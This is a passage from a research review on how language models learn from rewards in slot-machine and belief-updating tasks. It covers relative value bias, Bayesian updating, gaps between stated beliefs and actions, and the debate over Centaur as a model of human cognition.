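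GPT-5.5 scored only 0.14 because it usually called the reliable group along with one or both of the others, not because it was stuck. It still completed 87% of its tasks after the first change to a group that had never worked before. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher, at 0.38, but it tended to commit to one group, and after the same change it left out the reliable group on 34% of turns. Hedging can therefore lower an agent's score even though it protects the agent against this kind of change.

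Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure, a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86 and DeepSeek's to 0.74. Two less capable models, MiMo-V2.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, barely improved. So the stronger models failed to switch cleanly by default, but a sentence or two of instruction could change that. The same instruction would be worth adding to the planet game.

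*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) tested agents that compete for customers, half of whom change their preferences during rounds 31 to 40. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 improved fastest before the change, raising their win rates by 46 and 40 percentage points, but both ended about 19 points below their peaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped improving sooner but ended about 3 points above its peak. Fast early learning is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will revise what it has learned, although the fast learners may also have dropped more because they had gained more. The best models recovered within 15 rounds, while Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, needed 30.

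### Old machines in new pairs

A transfer test leaves the payoffs alone and changes the choice. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025), in *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*, adapted five such tests from experiments on people and gave them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. In one of them, the model chose within these four pairs of slot machines, whose payoffs varied by about a dollar around their averages:

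| Pair | Lower-paying machine | Higher-paying machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 | $18 |
| 2 | $21 | $24 |
| 3 | $27 | $30 |
| 4 | $33 | $36 |

After each choice, the program added the payoffs of both machines to the prompt. After 60 choices, it stopped giving feedback and asked the model to choose one machine from every possible pair, such as the $18 machine and the $21 machine. The $21 machine pays more, but it had always been paired with a better machine, while the $18 machine had been paired with a worse one. A player who has learned only which machine tends to win its pair will wrongly choose the $18 machine. Hayes and colleagues call this relative value bias.

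The prompts recorded payoffs in two ways. The neutral prompt listed only the two payoffs, while the comparison prompt also stated how they compared. Each combination of task, model and prompt was run 30 times, for 1,200 runs in all. Stating the comparisons raised average accuracy from 0.746 to 0.815 during learning, when the models chose within pairs of machines, but lowered it from 0.771 to 0.734 in the transfer test, when they chose outside those pairs.

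The next table shows how often the models chose the machine that had usually paid more than the one it was previously paired with. A higher rate than the ideal player's indicates a relative value bias.

| Task | Ideal player | Neutral prompt | Comparison prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses of up to 1 euro | 62.5% | 64% | 78% |
| Machines that pay 1 point or nothing | 75% | 74% | 79% |
| The four dollar pairs above | 62.5% | 72% | 93% |
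| Pairs and trios paying $14 to $86 | 97% | 81% | 94% |
| Safe and risky machines | 50% | 58% | 72% |

The bias was statistically clear in two tasks with the neutral prompt and in four with the comparison prompt. It could not appear in the task with trios because the machine with the better record was never the wrong choice there.

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest transfer accuracy, 0.847, but also the strongest bias, so a more capable model evidently isn't always less biased. In a shorter game with only the first two pairs, it chose the $21 machine over the $18 one in just one of 57 valid runs.

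In one task, the models also tended to prefer machines that won most of the time, even if they paid less on average, as people do. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024), the preprint of the same study, lists a pair from that task in which one machine always paid $28 and the other paid $27 four times in five and $42 otherwise. The second machine paid $30 on average but usually paid $1 less than the first.

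### How much weight comparisons get

Hayes and colleagues describe the bias with an equation for the value v that a payoff has for the player:

v = (1 − ω) × x(absolute) + ω × x(relative)

Here x(absolute) places the payoff on a scale from 0 to 1 between the lowest and highest payoffs seen so far in the game. x(relative) uses only the payoffs on the current trial, so in a pair it is 1 for the higher payoff and 0 for the lower. The parameter ω is the weight given to x(relative). The value v then replaces the raw payoff in the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

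Ignoring the small random variation, the $18 machine has an absolute value of 0.14 and the $21 machine 0.29. A player prefers the $21 machine at ω = 0 but the $18 machine once ω exceeds 0.125. The average fitted ω was 0.11 with the neutral prompt, just below that threshold, and 0.26 with the comparison prompt, well above it. At ω = 0.26, the $18 machine is worth 0.36 and the $21 machine 0.21.

Some cases are stronger than the averages. With the comparison prompt, every model except GPT-4 Turbo clearly preferred the $18 machine to the $33 one. In this equation, that preference requires an ω above 0.42.

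Unequal learning rates can produce some of the same errors. Hayes and colleagues also fitted separate rates for confirming and disconfirming results, which averaged 0.49 and 0.16 with the neutral prompt. Suppose a player with these rates always chooses a machine that wins 40% of the time over one that wins 10%, and always passes over a machine that wins 60% of the time for one that wins 90%. In the long run, the player will value the 40% machine at about 0.68 and the 60% machine at about 0.32. If those two machines are then paired, confirmation bias alone would make the player choose the worse one. The points task uses this design, and it is the only one of the five tasks in which equations without ω generally fitted best.

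Confirmation bias cannot explain the results with dollar amounts nearly as well. Even if a player learns unevenly, its estimate for each machine eventually settles within the range of payoffs that machine has given, and the ranges for the $18 and $33 machines do not overlap.

*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, an earlier paper by the same team, rules out a habit of repeating past choices as the cause of the bias, because its prompt listed the payoffs but not which machines the model had chosen. GPT-4 Turbo still chose the $21 machine over the $18 one in only 17% of runs. This rose to 87% when the prompt hid the pairs by listing each payoff on a separate line without numbering the rounds, and to 97% when the prompt asked the model to estimate both payoffs before choosing. The model could therefore identify the better machine from the listed payoffs, but usually did so only with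 these changes to the prompt.

The bias also appears in people and rats. *Humans and Rats*, a 2026 summary from INCIA, a neuroscience institute in Bordeaux, describes matched experiments in which both overvalued options that had been the best in their original pair. The researchers suggest that judging rewards relative to their surroundings is an efficient way to deal with a variable world. This explanation applies less obviously to a language model that has every payoff in its prompt. The model may instead have learned the bias from text written by people who think in comparisons.

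### Relative values inside a model

Hayes and colleagues also gave the dollar task to Gemma 7B, a Google model trained only to predict text, not as a chatbot. It chose the machine with the better record 61% of the time with the neutral prompt and 91% with the comparison prompt. An ideal player would choose it 62.5% of the time. A model can therefore show the bias without chatbot training, though Gemma showed it clearly only when the prompt spelled out the comparisons.

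They then recorded the activity of the 3,072 units in Gemma's last hidden layer just before each answer and tested whether it varied with the difference in absolute or relative value between the two machines. With the neutral prompt, 19% of the units tracked absolute value and 3% tracked relative value. With the comparison prompt, the figures were 2% and 72%.

The wording of the record thus changed both the model's choices and what its final layer represented. But this layer directly produces the answer, so its activity would follow relative value in any model about to choose by relative value. Recording from earlier layers, or altering the activity and observing the effect on choices, would show more about where the bias arises.

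Hayes and colleagues ran these experiments in March and April 2024, and an arXiv search found no transfer test of this kind on later models. The experiments also don't show how often the bias matters outside the laboratory. It could matter when an agent reads a log in which each supplier competed against a different rival, and then has to choose between two suppliers that never competed with each other.

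## Do a model's choices match the beliefs it states?

A learning rate fitted to a model's choices measures belief only if it agrees with other measures of belief. To check this, researchers can ask the model for a probability or, if the model is open, read the probabilities it gives to possible next words. In experiments, the strongest recent models mostly act on the probabilities they state, but weaker ones often do not. Very little of this evidence comes from slot-machine games.

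### The urn task and the learning rate

Two of the CogBench results seem to conflict. In the urn task, the best-known models gave much more weight to the prior odds than to new evidence, which suggests that they update slowly. Yet the same models generally had high learning rates in the four-pair learning task, where they seemed to update strongly after each payoff.

In one urn problem from Coda-Forno and colleagues, urn F holds eight red balls and two blue ones, and urn J holds two red and eight blue. Someone spins a wheel with six sections labeled F and four labeled J to choose an urn, then draws a red ball from it. The model has to estimate the probability that the ball came from urn F. The prior odds are 6 to 4 and a red ball is four times as likely to come from F, so the correct odds are 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86.

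To measure how much each clue counted, Coda-Forno and colleagues fitted this equation to the answers:

log(stated odds) = b₀ + b₁ × log(prior odds) + b₂ × log(likelihood ratio)

The likelihood ratio in this problem is 4. Under Bayes' rule, the wheel's weight (b₁) and the ball's weight (b₂) are both 1, and b₀ = 0. People gave the two clues similar weights, both below 1. A model that ignored the ball and copied the wheel would answer 0.6, which corresponds to b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.

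A model that copies the wheel's odds can still come close to the correct answer, because in some of the problems the wheel is the more informative clue. If the wheel favored F by 8 to 2 and the urns held six and four red balls out of ten, the correct answer would again be 0.86, and the model would say 0.8. This may be why all seven of the best-known models scored well on the task despite weighting the clues unevenly.

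The two tasks measure different things. The "prior" in the urn task is a number printed in the prompt, so b₁ measures how the model combines two given facts in an arithmetic problem. A learning rate measures how much weight the model gives the latest payoff relative to earlier ones, and the experimenter assumes the starting estimate. The experimenters never asked the models in the learning task how often they thought each machine paid. A model could easily overweight the last payoff relative to the previous ten and also underweight one ball relative to a printed base rate. The results are therefore compatible, but the urn task doesn't confirm the learning rates.

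### Reading beliefs about a coin

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave small open models texts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. They did not use the models' choices or stated numbers.

Before seeing any flips, every model favored heads. Telling the models how biased the coin was had little effect on those without instruction training, which kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Listing earlier flips worked better. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, though even 100 did not make them fully match the coin's true odds.

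Gupta and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining error comes from poor priors and not from faulty updating. Another of their experiments makes this doubtful. They showed the models 100 flips of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for the first 50 flips and 25% of the time after that. They then compared the models' predictions with those of a counting method in which old flips fade:

heads(new) = γ × heads(old) + 1 if the coin lands heads, or + 0 if it lands tails

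The count for tails works the same way, and the estimate is heads / (heads + tails). At γ = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian counting. At lower values, after enough flips, it becomes the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 1 − γ. The fitted values of γ can therefore be converted into learning rates:

| Model | Fitted γ | Equivalent learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instruction-trained | 0.91 | 0.09 |
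| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-trained | 0.31 | 0.69 |

At a γ of 0.47, a bad prior soon has little effect, since only about 2% of its original weight is left after five flips. But this way of updating also keeps the estimate from ever settling. For a coin whose chance of heads stays at 75%, the estimate would typically be off by about 26 percentage points, however many flips the model had seen.

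Some forgetting is useful when a coin changes, so the models might forget less with a steady coin. The low γ values could also reflect a tendency to repeat the last word, which would look like a high learning rate here. Even so, the table shows that models can differ greatly in how fast they revise a prediction when no choice is involved.

### Beliefs over many turns

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the coin task, each model saw one flip per turn for 100 turns. The prompt asked the model to predict the next flip, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to the answer "heads". They repeated each question with the answers in reverse order to cancel any preference for an answer's position.

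The predictions generally moved in the right direction, but by the wrong amount. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0% or 100%, which Samanta and colleagues call over-updating. They describe the agreement with Bayes' rule that Gupta and colleagues found as "highly circumstantial".

The wording of the question may explain part of the overshoot. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, heads is the best prediction for every flip, so a model could estimate that rate correctly and still give the answer "heads" a probability of 99%. Asking what percentage of flips will land heads would separate the model's estimate from its decision.

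Another task shows that a model can infer something without making good use of it. The prompt described four types of film viewer by their average ratings, then showed 50 ratings from a new viewer, with the film titles hidden. Samanta and colleagues asked which type the viewer was and how the viewer would rate one more film. The table shows the percentage of probability that would have to move to match an ideal reasoner's answer:

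| Model | Viewer's type | Rating of the next film |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61 | 28 |
| Llama 70B | 45 | 53 |
| Qwen 3B | 61 | 37 |
| Qwen 32B | 47 | 66 |

The larger models were better at identifying the viewer's type, but their rating predictions were further from the ideal reasoner's. The comparison is a little unfair because the ideal reasoner had the spread of each type's ratings, while the models were given only the averages. But several models predicted the rating better when the prompt named the type they had judged most likely, so they had evidently not been making full use of their own inference.

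Samanta and colleagues found a similar gap in medical triage, where patients exaggerated or played down their symptoms. The strongest models gave about 80% probability to the patient's true reporting style but did not reliably correct for it when judging how urgent the case was.

### Beliefs about an opponent's cards

A poker player has to combine the odds of each hand with evidence from the opponent's bets. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 stated beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B in two-player games. They compared these beliefs with two calculated answers, one based on the cards alone and one that also used the opponent's actions.

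Llama's beliefs were closer to the answer based on cards alone. The difference was statistically clear but only 0.014 on a distance measure that can reach about 1. Its changes in belief were three to six times too large, and their correlation with an ideal reasoner's changes was only about 0.06. Llama therefore revised its beliefs by a lot, but almost regardless of how strong the evidence was.

It also gave the worst hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. Ilanyan and Jain call this base-rate neglect, which is the opposite of the urn task result. One likely reason is that the urn prompt states the base rate, while a poker player has to work it out from the deck. A model's "weight on the prior" may depend largely on whether the prompt states the prior.

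### Gradual beliefs and sudden changes in behavior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat in-context learning as a build-up of evidence about what kind of text the model is reading. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of answers from someone with a certain personality, then measured how likely it was to answer a new question in the same way. Their account can be written as:

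log(odds) = log(prior odds) + k × N^(1 − a)

N is the number of examples, k is the strength of the evidence, and when a is positive, each further example counts for less. In this account, steering, which directly alters the model's internal activity, changes the prior odds. The equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

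Under the equation, behavior can change suddenly even though evidence builds up gradually. Suppose the log prior odds are −6, k is 1 and a is 0.5. The probability of the new behavior is about 2% after 4 examples, 12% after 16, 50% after 36 and 88% after 64. If payoffs work in a similar way, a model that stays with a losing machine may be revising its estimate after every loss, even though its choices don't change until the estimate crosses a threshold.

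Bigelow and colleagues infer the model's belief from its answers and then use that belief to predict the same answers, so the good fit is not independent evidence for the belief. Their equation also ignores the order of the examples, whereas the fits by Gupta and colleagues give recent coin flips more weight. Both results can hold, because order hardly matters when every example points the same way.

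Training can also target belief updating directly. Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to imitate an assistant that updates by Bayes' rule, an approach called Bayesian teaching. According to Samanta and colleagues, this improved the models' recommendations over repeated interactions, but the evaluation measured agreement with the assistant's choices. A model could learn to make those choices without being able to state the probabilities behind them, so a fuller test would measure both its choices and its stated probabilities.

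### What reasoning changes

Reasoning before answering usually makes a model's conclusions fit the evidence better. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested five models on the urn task and found that step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 9% on average, and stating the relevant principles first raised it by 3%. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) conclude in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that, with suitable tools, current models could already make complex belief updates in scientific work.

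The most detailed evidence comes from the game in which one of four buttons flashes red 90% of the time. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, an earlier version of the study already described, fitted an equation that separates memory for evidence from the use of it:

h(new) = (1 − m) × h(old) + new evidence

h is the accumulated evidence for each button. A player with m = 0 remembers everything equally well. A positive m means early evidence fades, and a negative m means it counts for more than later evidence. A second parameter, κ, determines how closely the player's choice follows h. The choice is random when κ is near zero, and the player nearly always names the button with the most evidence when κ is high.

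In most reasoning models, more reasoning moved m closer to zero and raised κ for the final choice. In one game, the evidence pointed to button C at first and to button A later. The fitted evidence for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b correctly switched from C to A when the model reasoned a lot, but stayed with C when it reasoned little.

Reasoning models were also the only ones whose success increased with game length, so the others apparently gained little from additional evidence. But κ for choosing which button to press remained well below the human level, consistent with the sampling weakness described earlier. All these "beliefs" are inferred from button presses, and the models never stated a probability.

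*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) analyzes 3,194 moves by gpt-oss-20b on a grid, using beliefs and preferences inferred from the model's internal activity. These predicted 29% of its moves when inferred before reasoning and 45% when inferred after it. In three examples of failure, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but moved into the wall anyway.

### Stated beliefs and decisions on the same problem

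Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, asked seven models how likely various future events were, then let them bet at market odds. A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the market gives it 60% should bet on it. Each model bet on the side its stated belief favored at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. The models' bets were fairly consistent across two versions of the betting task, with correlations of 85% to 90%.

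The models saw the market price only after stating their beliefs, so the price could have changed those beliefs. This would explain smaller bets better than bets on the wrong side, because a model that lowered its estimate from 70% towards a price of 60% would still have a reason to bet on the event.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for a probability and a medical diagnosis in separate conversations, so that neither answer could influence the other. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information about a patient, adding the diagnosis would not improve predictions of the patient's true condition. In all 16 combinations of model and medical task, the diagnosis was still linked to the true condition after accounting for the stated probability. Adding the diagnosis reduced the prediction error by an average of 15%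 for Llama 4 Scout, but only about 5% or 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and two settings of GPT-5. The stronger models' stated probabilities therefore left out a small amount of their information about the patient.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6. They asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case could account for all the answers.

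For the most capable models, one stated probability could largely predict the model's choices, with more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the same decision as a bet. This difference may explain some of the mismatches that Pal and colleagues found in older models.

These experiments compare answers to the same question, but a model can reach a different belief each time it reasons about it. Smolin and Wilder tested this by generating several passages of reasoning about one case and asking for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the passages. Probabilities also generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. A fair comparison should therefore take the probability and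 the decision from the same run.

*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compares models' actions with their stated beliefs in games with hidden information. After every action, the model states its belief in response to a separate prompt that doesn't show the action. In situations where the action depended on the state of the game, agreement between action and stated belief was 0.19 above chance for a Qwen model, 0.17 above chance for a Mistral model, and 0.04 below chance for OLMo. On average, the stated beliefs were further from the correct ones than those of a player who never updated.

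*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses a task closer to a bandit task, since the model chooses a series of experiments. The study compares the model's stated beliefs with beliefs calculated from how often it selected each ingredient. But a model might select an ingredient often because it is uncertain about that ingredient, so selection frequency is a poor measure of how well the model expects it to work.

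### A bandit game with both measures

A brief search found no bandit experiment in which a language model states its payoff estimates on every trial. CogBench's restless bandit comes close, because the model rates its confidence after each choice. But the scale runs from "this was a guess" to "very certain", so it doesn't record how much the model thinks either machine pays.

The missing experiment would be simple to run. Before each choice, the program would make two copies of the prompt, using one to ask the model which machine to play and the other to ask how often each machine pays. It would add only the choice and its payoff to the record for the next trial. For a reasoning model, the program would make the copies after the model had finished reasoning, so that both answers followed the same reasoning.

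The copies matter because stating an estimate can change the choice, as it did when Hayes and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo estimate both payoffs before choosing. Researchers can ask a language model about a belief and then erase the question, which they can't do with a person.

The stated estimates would give the learning rates directly, without a softmax rule. If a model's stated estimate for machine K goes from 50% to 60% after a win and then to 57% after a loss, its learning rate is 0.2 for the win and 0.05 for the loss. Researchers could compare these rates with the ones they fit to the choices:

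| Rates from stated estimates | Rates from choices | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher for wins | Higher for wins | Optimism bias in the beliefs |
| Equal | Higher for wins | Repetition, or another influence on choices |
| Equal and falling over time | Higher for wins | Counting that the fitted equation mistakes for optimism |
| Higher for wins | Equal | Choices that do not follow the stated estimates |

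Even if a model's choices match its stated beliefs, it might count wins only when asked for a percentage and use some other method to choose. Researchers could check this by testing whether the stated estimates predict the next choice better than the last payoff and the last choice do. They should also allow for rounding, because a model that answers in steps of 5% would appear to ignore many small losses, which could look like optimism.

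## How far can the results be compared with those of people?

In the first casino game, Claude's learning rate for good outcomes was 0.86 and the average person's was 0.36. Both rates come from the same equation, but Claude and the people played under different conditions, some of which could change a fitted learning rate even if they learned in the same way.

### Memory and money

A person in that game has to remember the results of eight symbols, while Claude had every earlier result in its prompt. Forgetting can look like fast learning, because a player who remembers only a symbol's latest payoff will base their estimate entirely on it, which the Rescorla-Wagner rule describes as a learning rate of 1.

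In Collins (2025), *A habit and working memory model*, people learned which of three keys was correct for each of two to six pictures, with feedback that was always truthful. With two pictures they were soon close to perfect, but with six they improved only gradually. A person's fitted learning rate therefore depends partly on how much there is to remember.

A language model can also give little weight to old results, as the small models that Gupta and colleagues tested on coin flips did. But the old results are still in its prompt, so a high learning rate can't mean the model has lost them. Researchers could make the conditions more alike by showing people the same written list, or by cutting the model's list to the last few results.

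The people in the original experiment played for real cents, whereas Claude's half dollars existed only in the text. If people are optimistic because winning feels good, that cause has no clear counterpart in Claude. However, the difference between winning and avoiding a loss may matter less to people than expected. In one of Collins's groups, 30 people played half of their rounds to gain points and half to avoid losing them, and behaved the same way in both. The models in *Semantic Bandits*, by contrast, explored much more when the payoffs were negative. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but negative payoffs in a prompt can evidently affect how a model plays even when it has nothing real to lose.

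### Runs and reference groups

Wang and colleagues treat each of a model's 200 runs in the reversal game as a simulated participant. With 200 people, the average could be used to learn something about people outside the experiment, because the participants would differ in age, memory and habits. A model's runs all use the same weights and instructions, and differ only through random payoffs and randomness in the model's answers, so extra runs just give a more precise figure for that model with that prompt. The experiment tested three models, so its sample size for claims about language models in general is three.

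Describing a different person in each prompt does not solve the problem. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) gave models interview-style descriptions of real participants, including their age, nationality and education. The descriptions hardly changed how well the models predicted those participants' choices, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, depending on the model.

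Repeated runs are also well suited to testing whether a change in the prompt changes how a model plays. A researcher can give one model two prompts that differ by a single word, 200 times each, without any run influencing a later one, whereas people remember the first version when they see the second. These experiments need no human comparison and are probably the method's greatest strength.

When researchers compare models with people, they often use human data from other studies. The human figures in the reversal game come from another team's experiment, and Wang and colleagues compare them with model results on both the fixed and the random schedule, though they can't be a close match for both. The other team also excluded people who did badly, and the same rule would probably have excluded most of DeepSeek's runs on the fixed schedule. Comparing all of a model's runs with only the people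 who learned the task exaggerates the gap between them.

### When "someone else" plays

Rewriting a task as text can also change what it measures. In *Information about action outcomes differentially affects learning from self-determined versus imposed choices* (Chambon, Théro and colleagues, 2020), people pressed the key themselves on forced trials, but in Claude's version "someone else" both decided and played.

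People can respond differently to instructed choices and to observation. *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning*, which mixed free and instructed choices, found higher learning rates in the free ones. But *Social Learning as a Way to Overcome Choice-Induced Preferences?*, which covers humans and rhesus macaques, describes learning from someone else's errors as much easier than learning from one's own. A human-like player should learn less from Claude's watched visits than from free choices if those visits resemble instructed trials, but more, at least from bad outcomes, if they resemble observation. We can't tell which comparison is right from equal weights for good and bad outcomes alone, so the size of the learning rate matters too.

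One argument for Claude's version is that the observer's lack of choice may matter most. The social-learning paper lists three differences between watching an error and making one: the observer did not choose, did not act and did not miss a reward. It plays down the last two because the brain responds similarly to one's own actions and failures and to another's, and it concludes that choice is the main cause. That reasoning depends on evidence about primate brains, so it gives little support for treating the three differences as interchangeable in a language model.

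A closer copy of the human task would use a line such as "the casino selected Machine K for you, and you played it". Researchers could vary who decided, who played and whether the points counted, making eight versions with identical payoffs.

### Do people learn by this rule?

Comparing learning rates also assumes that the Rescorla-Wagner rule describes people reasonably well, and psychologists disagree about that. Collins reanalyzed seven datasets with 594 participants and found no sign of standard learning from prediction errors after accounting for working memory.

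The main evidence comes from people's mistakes. Each picture had one correct key and two wrong ones. Someone who learns from bad outcomes should avoid whichever wrong key they have tried more often. People did this when there were few pictures. With six pictures, the tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that included that many, and in two datasets people's later mistakes tended to repeat earlier ones. Models that combined working memory with prediction-error learning could not reproduce this pattern, even when the prediction-error part ignored bad outcomes completely.

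A combination of working memory and habit could. In Collins's model, the habit strength H of a key grows each time the person presses it for that picture, whether the answer was right or wrong:

H(new) = H(old) + α × (1 − H(old))

The learning rate α can be smaller after errors, but H still goes up. With α at 0.1, a key's H rises from 0.33 to 0.40 after one press and 0.46 after two, even if both were mistakes. A player with only this habit would do no better than chance. But working memory helps the player make good choices, and habit then makes the player more likely to repeat them. In simulations of a game with two slot machines, the resulting behavior looked much like ordinary reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

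Prediction errors may still play some part, because a model with all three processes could also reproduce the pattern of mistakes, although it fitted worse. Six of the seven datasets used truthful feedback, unlike a slot machine's, but the seventh used random feedback and its results supported the same explanation.

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, found a different weakness in the standard equations. They had 862 people choose among four options whose payoffs drifted, then tested how well several models predicted the choices of people whose data had not been used to fit the models. The best reinforcement-learning equation, which included a term for repeating choices, predicted 60.6% of choices correctly, compared with 68.3% for a neural network with a flexible memory and 25% for guessing.

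They then replaced the equation's update rules with small neural networks that could learn any rule but still kept only one value per option. Accuracy was practically unchanged at 60.8%. A single running estimate for each option therefore leaves out things about the past that people use, and a more flexible learning rule does not make up for them.

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) suggests that the estimate might work differently. In a program that an AI system wrote to predict people's choices in a similar game, the latest payoff replaces the chosen option's old value, while the values of the other options drift towards the recent average. The program predicts that a high payoff on the last trial encourages people to repeat a choice, but earlier high payoffs encourage them to switch. This prediction would be easy to test on a language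 model's choices.

A person and a language model could both have a fitted learning rate of 0.4 for different reasons. The person may be combining a memory of the last payoff with a habit, while the model may be tallying the results in its prompt. They would behave alike in the game used to estimate the rate, but could behave very differently if there were more machines to remember or if the list of results were removed.

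The equations are still useful. They predict people's choices far better than guessing does, and their few parameters are easy to interpret. A low learning rate for losses also fairly describes a player who rarely switches after losing, as long as it isn't taken as a measurement of the process behind the player's choices.

### The dispute over Centaur

Centaur, the version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on human choices, shows how closely a language model can match people's behavior. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained it on data from 160 experiments, in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices. They held back 10% of the participants for testing and scored each model by the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, so lower scores are better.

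Centaur typically gave a probability of 64% to the choice the person made, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for the specialized equations that psychologists use. Their scores were 0.44, 0.58 and 0.56, where lower is better. Centaur also did better than the others when the story of the two-step task changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and in a bandit game with three machines, although its training data included no games with that many machines.

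Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked whether it was using the tasks at all. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed the prompt in three ways:

| What the prompt contained | Centaur against the specialized equations |
|---|---|
| The record of the session, without instructions | Better on all four tasks |
| The record, with an order always to answer J | Better on all four tasks |
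| Only the person's earlier choices | Better on two of the four tasks |

Researchers have concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reaches a similar conclusion from a separate analysis.

The instruction to answer J is the weakest of these tests. Centaur was trained to predict what a participant will do, and the rest of the prompt showed a participant who did not always answer J, so a good predictor should disregard the instruction. The result with only earlier choices is more damaging. It shows that Centaur can beat the specialized equations on some tasks without knowing what the person was choosing between, though this is partly a criticism of the equations. Centaur did predict best with the full prompt in all four tasks, so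 it was using some of the information that the shortened prompts left out.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that Centaur's creators had not answered its questions about the critique. The article quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who had no part in either study, as saying that the broader program is "not refuted" but that the burden of proof has shifted. In their 2026 paper, Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on tasks outside its training data, and it predicted people's choices better than the model it came from, by 0.28 standard deviations on average. This makes pure memorization of the training tasks unlikely, but people may repeat and alternate their answers in similar ways across many tasks.

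The most direct answer comes from *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, which trained 14 smaller models on Centaur's data and tested eight of them on 27 experiments with parts of the prompt removed. On a scale where 1 is the accuracy with the full prompt and 0 is chance, removing the instructions lowered average accuracy to 0.84. Replacing the details of what people saw and won with phrases such as "some points" lowered it to −0.12, and leaving only the earlier choices lowered it to −0.26.

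Removing the instructions again had little effect, but earlier choices alone were generally not enough. The models also needed information about what people had seen and won. Scores below chance suggest that the altered prompts disrupted the models' predictions as well as removing information, since a model that only lacked information could score at chance by assigning equal probabilities. The drop in scores may therefore overstate how much the models normally depend on those details. The results also come from smaller relatives of Centaur, although several predicted people's choices in the training experiments as well as Centaur did.

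A model that predicts people's choices well may still not play like them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* gives the example of a player who always repeats the last choice. This rule correctly predicts most of a person's choices in a reversal game, because people mostly repeat, but a player following it would never adapt to the reversal. When Centaur made its own choices in the horizon task, it did not explore more in the longer games or improve over the course of them, as people do. Yet Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's scores and directed exploration in the same task were similar to people's. The two teams summarized its play with different statistics, so fitting both sets of runs in the same way would be a sensible next step.

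Even a perfect imitation of people's choices would not show that a model reaches them by the same process. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* reports that language models with no training on the two-step task came close to Centaur's fit when given a description of the task, and that some of the differences were not statistically significant. The paper calls it an "ascription fallacy" to explain a machine's output by a theory of human thinking just because the output matches that of people. This warning applies more strongly to a chatbot that resembles people only in one fitted parameter.

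### Other wordings and newer versions

A measure should give about the same result when an unimportant detail changes. The reversal game partly tests this, because each model played it on two schedules and Wang and colleagues fitted two equations to the choices. Each table cell gives the learning rate on the fixed schedule and then on the random one.

| Model | Gains, two-rate model | Losses, two-rate model | Gains, extended model | Losses, extended model |
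|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.42, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.47, 0.52 | 0.02, 0.02 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.37, 0.38 | 0.14, 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.20, 0.18 | 0.12, 0.11 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.08, 0.09 |

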